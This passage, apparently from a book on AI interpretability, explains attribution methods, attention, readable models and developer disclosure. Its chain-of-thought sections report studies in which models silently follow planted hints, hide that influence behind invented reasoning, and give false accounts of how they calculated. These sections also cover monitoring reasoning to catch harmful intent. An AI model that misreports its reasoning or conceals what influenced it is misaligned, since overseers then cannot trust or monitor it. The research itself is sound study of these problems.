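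LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes in a wider neighbourhood than the gradient does. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes it as approximating a model's behaviour near one input with a simpler, interpretable model. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For text, this means leaving out different words.
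2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.
4. Report the weights in that formula as the scores.

If the copies of our applicant all have five years in the job and zero, one or two missed payments, the outputs are 0.75, −0.7 and −3.0. The best-fitting straight line through these outputs falls by about 1.88 per missed payment.

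All three figures describe the network correctly, but they measure different things. An applicant who asks what would have happened without the missed payment needs the 1.45. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to gradient scores because they measure the response to tiny changes, while people usually ask about larger ones. It also objects to scores that come from removing words, because the model may never have been trained on the garbled text that results. The model's output for "the because missed" might reveal very little about how it handles ordinary sentences.

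### Dividing the credit between two words

Removing one word at a time also goes wrong when words work together. Suppose an (invented) model rates film reviews, with positive numbers for praise:

| Words in the review | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | 1 |

How much each word contributes to the final rating of 1 depends on which one we add first. If we add "not" first, it changes the rating by −1, and "bad" then changes it by +2. If we add "bad" first, it changes the rating by −2, and "not" then changes it by +3.

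In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members by averaging over all the possible orders. The Shapley value of "not" is therefore (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1, and that of "bad" is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0. For n inputs, the value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. A text of 30 words has about a billion subsets, so SHAP, the usual method for applying Shapley values to models, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists two difficulties with SHAP: the computation and deciding what "removing" an input should mean.

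Shapley values always add up to the whole change in the output, here 1 + 0 = 1, but that doesn't make them a complete account of it. "Bad" gets a score of zero even though deleting it would change the rating from 1 to −1. Sun notes that scores for single words can't capture interactions like this one, so some methods score pairs of words or longer spans.

The scores also depend on the baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there". A loan application can't have no years in it, so we have to compare our applicant with somebody else:

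| Comparison applicant | Score for her five years | Score for her missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| two years, no missed payments | +1.29 | −1.66 |
| eight years, no missed payments | −1.40 | −1.13 |

Her time in the job counts for her in the first row and against her in the second. Another year there would raise her log-odds from −0.70 to −0.02, but someone who read only the second row might conclude that she had stayed in the job too long.

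### Scores no better than a coin flip

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends well beyond these examples. Their theorem covers every scoring method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

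The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and to follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

Suppose a user wants to test from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls with years in the job. The test's sensitivity is how often it correctly identifies a falling output, and its specificity is how often it correctly identifies a rising one. According to the theorem, the two add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than flipping a coin, where each is 0.5.

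A model with a single input shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at five years minus the output at the baseline, say two years. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 at two years to 1 at five. Another's might rise from 0 at two years to 2 at four, then fall to 1 at five. Both models give a score of 1, but at five years the first output is rising and the second is falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

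This result concerns the worst case, and the methods do work for some models, such as linear ones. The plain gradient is also reliable for the narrower question of what a small enough change would do. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in more typical cases. They considered models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the true direction at x = 1 for between a quarter and half of these models.

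Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real tables and images, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and compared the results with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both about which direction of change would raise the output and about whether the output was sensitive to the input. LIME and plain gradients could do better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance. They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it, which is how we know the applicant would gain from another year.

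The theorem applies less directly to text because it assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or absent. Even so, the score of zero for "bad" shows that complete and linear scores can mislead about words.

When inputs are correlated, a faithful ranking of them can change when the developer retrains the model. In the earlier example where x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training, one run ended with the weights (1.5, −0.5), and starting from the opposite side would have given (−0.5, 1.5). The two models fit the data equally well but rank the inputs in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

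### Attention as an explanation

A transformer already computes attention weights, such as the 0.88 for "missed" and 0.12 for "a" in the earlier example. These weights look like input scores and take no extra work to obtain, so a reader could easily take them for the importance of each word.

But a weight only sets how much of a value vector the head passes on. If both value vectors were (3, 1), the output would be (3, 1) whatever the weights were. If the value vector for "missed" were (0, 0), the head would pass on nothing from that word despite its weight of 0.88. In later layers, the vector at "missed" also contains information from other words, so even a correct reading of the weight wouldn't identify a single word as the source.

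In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) summarises the supporting evidence, which is that attention weights don't always match other measures of importance and that researchers can sometimes change them without much effect on the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied, also in 2019, that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. They have a point, because the existence of other weights that give the same answer doesn't prove that the actual weights played no part. Wang and colleagues found that the name mover heads in GPT-2 attend to "Mary" and copy it, but they knew this from altering the heads and watching the output, not from the attention pattern alone.

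Kancharla compared attention with Integrated Gradients and SHAP on DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while a method that combines attention across all layers often highlighted punctuation and a marker at the start of the text. Kancharla concludes that Integrated Gradients was the most reliable of the three, but he judged the methods partly by whether the highlighted words made sense to people. Sun calls this plausibility, as distinct from faithfulness. If the network stores information at the punctuation, a more plausible explanation might be less accurate.

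Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a stricter test. They scored the sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, rather than words, on a sentiment task, then switched features off or strengthened them to measure their true effects. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two simpler methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed poorly with the measured effects, and most of the correlations with those effects could have been due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Agreement among several methods is therefore not good evidence that what they highlight mattered.

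### Carrying the one

A language model can also explain its answers in words. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues had traced the sum with attribution graphs and found a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that one path through the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit. For example, if the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, so the two skills need not be related.

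Haiku wrote that explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it is better evidence of how the model reached the answer. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step Claude had written down, the square root of 64. But a chain of thought can still be false. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of false reasoning than the backward steps are, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes and may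 have missed the calculation.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a network takes hours for each prompt, and outsiders can't do it on a closed model at all. A cheaper test looks only at the text. Yanda Chen and colleagues used it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with the same six kinds of hint:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
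2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, C, and another was a claim that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Three others put C in the question's metadata, revealed which answer an automatic grader expected, or presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth only reordered the options.

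Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young tested 12 newer or less studied models, nearly all with open weights, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of those cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size had almost no bearing on the result. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. Its overall figure was 82.6%, and the two procedures disagreed much more about some of the hints:

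| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably arises because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then give other grounds for the answer. The phrase search counted that as an acknowledgment, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more generous judge. A single percentage for the honesty of a model's reasoning therefore means little without the wording of the hints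 and the instructions to the judge.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of what a transformer computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When allowed to generate more text, models mentioned the hint much more often, in some settings up to 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. For example, a model might read the professor's opinion, write an argument for C that never mentions him, and then choose C because of that argument.

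That is a fair defence of the word "faithful", but it wouldn't help a reader who wanted to know why the model's reasoning favoured C. In the loan case, the model could base its decision on its stated reasoning about income, while the applicant's postcode tilted that reasoning towards refusal. The chain of thought would then omit the postcode's influence, which is what the applicant most needed to know about.

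### Whether the answer depends on the steps

If the chain of thought produces the answer, changing the steps should change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 models by measuring how often a step was necessary and how often one step alone was enough to recover the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the study calls such reasoning decorative. By contrast, on five of the six tasks, 74 to 88% of the steps were necessary for OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and almost none was sufficient alone.

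"Decorative" may be too strong. GPT-2 could complete the sentence about Mary and John without its name movers because other heads took over, but this didn't show that the name movers were unused when present. A model that loses one written step might similarly recover it from the next step or work it out again. A model could also easily do the study's sentiment task without any written steps.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models questions along with conflicting information, such as the suggestion that the astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. It then compared the reasoning a model gave when it reached opposite conclusions about the same question. These texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that had reached the same conclusion, and usually only the final attribution differed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its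 answer. This suggests that a reader who had seen only the steps would often have been unable to guess the conclusion. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because a similarity score can easily miss a single decisive sentence.

### When a model has to write things down

The case for trusting a chain of thought is stronger on hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before producing a token. A result from the last layer can return to the first only through the text the model writes. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, some of the intermediate results have to appear in that text.

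*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, proposes reading models' reasoning to catch harmful intentions before the models act on them. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can detect the behaviour they are worried about, even if it omits much of what a full explanation would include.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They repeated an experiment that Scott Emmons and colleagues had run only on Gemini models. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly, while a complex hint required the model to work it out. For example, the answer might be the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2, which means option C.

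All eleven models followed simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 silently chose the hinted option 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option without a hint, while the difference for gpt-oss-120b was 3 points. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 5 points, and most of the other models were close to zero. The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it had received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

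The experiment can't show whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't work them out silently or because writing out the calculation made them less inclined to use them. A problem that is hard for one model may also be easy for another. Most of the models needed written steps to find the remainder of a product of two large numbers, but Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points of accuracy without them. The protection therefore has to be measured separately for each model, and as models improve, they may do more without writing anything down.

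Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done without it. For every model and type of hint that required a calculation, the rate of silent following was at most 30%, even where writing out the steps made little difference to accuracy. They suspect that models learned this habit in training, in which case different training could remove it.

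They saw some sign of that in OLMo-3, whose developer published copies from several stages of training. After the first stage of training on example responses, the model followed simple hints in 19% of cases and concealed doing so in 43% of those. It often wrote that its own calculation gave C, noted that the metadata listed B, and chose B. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often, but the share it concealed rose to 57%. It now tended to find a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. This result covers one family of models and one set of questions, but it shows that a model can become less suggestible without becoming more open about the hints it follows.

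In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that chain-of-thought monitorability had decreased substantially compared with earlier models.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They still want people to use it for communication and monitoring, provided that anyone who offers it as an explanation tests whether it is faithful and reports the result. Their position is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's than the two titles suggest, since neither group would accept a chain of thought as an explanation merely because it reads well.

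### Raw reasoning and what the user sees

Users of commercial products often can't see the chain of thought itself, although the discussion so far assumes access to it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that many companies show only a summary, or nothing, either to withhold parts they consider sensitive or to protect a competitive advantage. In its preliminary tests, the summaries for GPT-5 often left out most of the reasoning, while those for Claude remained useful on every prompt. Summarizing is another step at which information can be lost, so if a summary doesn't mention a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the raw reasoning did.

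The final answer is even less informative than the chain of thought. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. This is a rough measure, since a word such as "professor" can appear for other reasons. In some models the gap was very large: gpt-oss-120b referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Anyone who runs that model on their own computer can find the hint by reading the reasoning. Someone using a product that shows only the answer would see a confident argument for the wrong option and no sign that the hint had influenced it.

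## Models built to be readable

Every method discussed so far tries to explain a finished network. A developer could instead restrict the model before training so that a person can read the result. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this intrinsic interpretability in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They require the readable parts to be part of the computation, so that changing one changes the output.

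### Rules and curves

The lender's repayment formula passes that test, but it gives every extra year in a job the same weight. Sparse decision trees and generalised additive models can capture more complicated patterns and still be readable.

A decision tree is readable only if it is small, so some training methods charge for size. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a search for the model with the lowest value of

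share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

where the size could be the number of endpoints in the tree. Suppose one tree has 5 endpoints and gets 12% of cases wrong, and another has 20 and gets 8% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.17 and 0.28, so the small tree wins. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.125 and 0.10, and the large tree wins.

Older programs build a tree by choosing the best first question, then the best next one, without going back. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. Finding the best tree is computationally hard in the worst case, but a program called CORELS, which builds lists of rules, took less than a minute to find the best list for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

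- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone who reads the model can see that, for 19-year-olds with no record, it predicts an arrest for a man but not for a woman, and can object to that.

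A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight of a linear formula with a curve:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Training sets the shape of each curve, and a reader can study them one at a time. For the lender, f₀ might be 0.2 and the curves might pass through these (invented) values:

| Years in job | Effect on log-odds | Missed payments | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
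| 5 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 2 | −2.6 |

An applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment has log-odds of 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.2, or a probability of 0.45. The first five years add 1.7 and the next five add only 0.3, which a single weight can't represent.

In the lender's two-unit network, the effect of a missed payment depends on another input. A GAM of this kind can't represent that dependence without adding a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can view as a grid. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so a GAM has to leave most of them out to stay readable.

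### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of them.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs accurately while using different inputs from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the proprietary program for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could produce those scores without using race.

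She also argues that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, particularly for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

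In her best-known example, the short rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. This is good evidence against paying for a secret score, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complicated ones, because COMPAS may not be very complicated. She also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, which supports her claim more directly.

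Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If a clerk enters each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. With three factors, about 3% will.

Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's low opinion of explanations for black boxes but not her optimism about accuracy. They argue that in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, choosing an interpretable model may mean accepting a less accurate one, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly.

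### Accuracy on tables of data

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured the gap on two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The most accurate black box was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

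They assumed there were enough tutors and assessors for only a quarter of the cases. They therefore measured both overall accuracy and precision among the top quarter, which is the share of flagged cases that really were failing students or expensive houses.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
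| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best readable model was within a percentage point of XGBoost in overall accuracy on both problems. There was no gap in precision for students, but XGBoost was seven points more precise for houses. Out of 1,000 inspections, the decision tree would send inspectors to about 220 wrong houses and XGBoost to about 150. The type of readable model also mattered, since a lender or school that insisted on a decision tree could lose much more accuracy than one that accepted logistic regression.

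Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output for one student or house and to name its most important input. On average, people did no better with the readable models than with black boxes, and found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a tree diagram named the input at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

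This is a fair warning against assuming that users will understand a model because an expert can read it. However, predicting one output is a different task from checking how a model works. A defendant's lawyer could look for a mistake in the rule list, but she couldn't do that with a black box, even if she were good at predicting its outputs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap between them and readable models, but it does show how much accuracy varies among readable models. On tasks that required predicting a number, the Explainable Boosting Machine (a GAM that builds its curves from many small corrections) did best, a method that searches for a short mathematical formula did about as well, and ordinary linear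 models were among the worst. On yes-or-no tasks, most methods performed similarly.

A readable model can therefore recover some of the accuracy that a simple formula loses, but building it can take more computing time. A program that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree-building program, and produced smaller trees with similar accuracy. Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

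### From columns to sentences

These results concern tables with named columns, which sentences don't have. If a model treats each word as an input, its meaning depends on the words around it. In the earlier film-review example, a model that only added up the ratings of single words would give "not bad" −3 instead of +1.

A term for the pair could correct this by adding 4. But the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss form about 20 billion pairs, and the meaning of many sentences depends on more than two words or on their order. The output is also one of all those tokens, whereas the models of Bell and colleagues output only yes or no.

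A readable model for text would first have to turn the words into inputs with stable meanings, such as "the writer liked the film". The hidden layers of a neural network do roughly this, but nobody can read those layers. Images pose the same problem. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

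### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a layer of named concepts before the output:

input → concepts → output

People or programs label the training examples with concepts, and training penalises the model for errors in both its concept scores and its final prediction. A lender could train a model this way to read application letters and score two concepts, "stable job" and "recent debt problems". A linear formula would then turn these scores into a decision.

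If the formula receives only the listed concepts, the model can't use any other information. A letter might mention that the applicant is about to inherit a house, but the decision can't take this into account unless the list includes a concept for it. Many designs therefore add a side channel of unnamed numbers. This usually improves accuracy, but it also lets information affect the decision without passing through a named concept.

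The largest language model of this type appears to be Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It has about 8 billion weights and learned to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. To name the model's concepts, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

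The concepts come after the transformer layers and just before the step that scores the possible tokens. In simplified form, the score of token y is

score(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ (kᵢ · w_y) + u · w_y

where cᵢ is the value of concept i, kᵢ is its direction, w_y is the output vector for the token, and u is everything without a name. Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed, and can raise or lower a concept to change the output.

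Even a small unnamed part can determine which token the model chooses. Suppose "payment" gets 2.1 from named concepts and 0.9 from the unnamed part, while "deadline" gets 2.3 and 0.2. "Payment" wins by 3.0 to 2.5, and named concepts contribute 70% of its score, but "deadline" would have won if only the named concepts had counted.

To limit this bypass, some developers train the side channel to carry no information about the named concepts, while others make its directions perpendicular to the concepts' directions. Values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, so the second method doesn't guarantee independent information. A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't indicate. For example, if a model can score "stable job" anywhere from 0 to 1, it might learn to give slightly higher scores to applicants from certain postcodes.

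The sum also explains only the last step of the computation. It might show that the concept "Texas" raised the score for "Austin", but not why "Texas" was active. That was determined in the transformer layers below, which are still hard to read.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

OpenAI researchers tried to make those layers readable as well. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream, and superposition can spread one feature over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which each neuron had only a few connections.

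Their models learned to predict Python code by ordinary gradient-based training, except that after each step the program kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept nearly all the weights at first and gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. The program also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues traced it through nine connections:

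1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
3. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

Suppose the attention score is 6 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. Softmax then gives the mark a weight of 0.95. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark, and 0 for any other token, the head outputs 0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which closing mark is chosen.

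A second circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, while a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below the threshold. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause errors, and they did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, which suggests that those may use a similar method.

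To compare circuit sizes, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks of this kind and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a fixed standard, replacing the value of every other part of the model with its average. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing the circuits from the sparse model also badly damaged its performance on the tasks.

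The researchers interpreted three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each still took about a day. Some of the parts also had other uses. The main parts of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

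*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people can understand what individual weights do. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were interpretable, far more than in ordinary models.

### What readability costs in a language model

Weight-sparse transformers have the clearest drawback. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary transformers of similar ability. Better software and training methods could reduce this, but the researchers don't expect such models ever to be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones, or to match the abilities of the best. They also haven't kept the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

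They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, by training the two together with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

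It is harder to judge how much concept bottlenecks reduce performance. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The concept bottleneck could have caused the shortfall, but so could the shorter training or the unusual method of filling in masked tokens.

Guide Labs also made a fairer comparison by training models with and without concepts on the same computing budgets, which varied by a factor of about a thousand. It found that concepts made the models slightly less efficient, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and that larger models relied more on named concepts. These results are encouraging, but they come from a developer testing its own design.

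In a small replication, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares a Steerling-style model with 6.07 million parameters to an ordinary one with 4.21 million. The added parts make up about 31% of the small Steerling-style model, while the concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B, so a gap between the small models might not appear between large ones.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey, says that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. In another survey from that year, Gao, Meng and colleagues think that interpretability and performance need not conflict, but they define interpretable models broadly enough to include mixtures of experts. By that definition, gpt-oss-120b is partly interpretable because anyone can see which experts ran in each layer, but this doesn't reveal what any of them computed.

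Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could easily do this, since Billa and colleagues limited the training of each final model to five minutes on one processor core. The developer of a large language model would have to train a second language model, and a weight-sparse one would need at least 100 times as much computation as the first to perform as well.

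## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Most people who rely on a language model had no part in building it. What they can learn about it depends on what the developer releases and what the law requires the developer, or a bank that uses the model, to disclose.

### What each level of access lets an outsider check

The least a developer can provide is documentation, such as a model card that describes the model and reports its test results. Readers can look for gaps and contradictions and later hold the company to its statements, but they have to take the test results on trust.

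Query access lets outsiders send prompts and study the replies, usually through an API. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's latest AI Index, reports that API access was the most common way for companies to release models in 2025, and that few of them published their training code. A researcher with query access can repeat a benchmark, search for harmful answers, or change one fact in a loan application and see whether the answer changes. But the developer can replace the model at any time, so the findings may not hold a month later.

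Open weights solve that problem, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running the same one. Outsiders also need the weights for activation patching, ablation and nearly every other method of recovering a mechanism. According to Zingg and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 have open weights, but their developers have published neither the training data nor the training code.

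A full release, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo models or the Swiss public model Apertus, includes the training data and the code as well. With the data, an outsider can search for the source of a passage, as OLMoTrace does, or check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training set. If they were, a high score is poor evidence of ability.

Such releases are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Zingg and colleagues list more than a dozen models as fully transparent, but they accept a release with some of the data missing if the developer has published a large part of it. Mozilla either used a stricter standard or didn't count those models as notable.

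### What a full release leaves out

Zingg and colleagues argue that open models, though often compared to open-source software, differ from it in an important way. Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can compile the code and compare the result with the program bit by bit. But training a language model again wouldn't reproduce the same weights, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

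Researchers have tried to make developers' claims about how they trained a model verifiable. One method of verifiable training works for models with about a billion weights but isn't yet efficient enough for the largest ones. Another runs the training in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and so far this method has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

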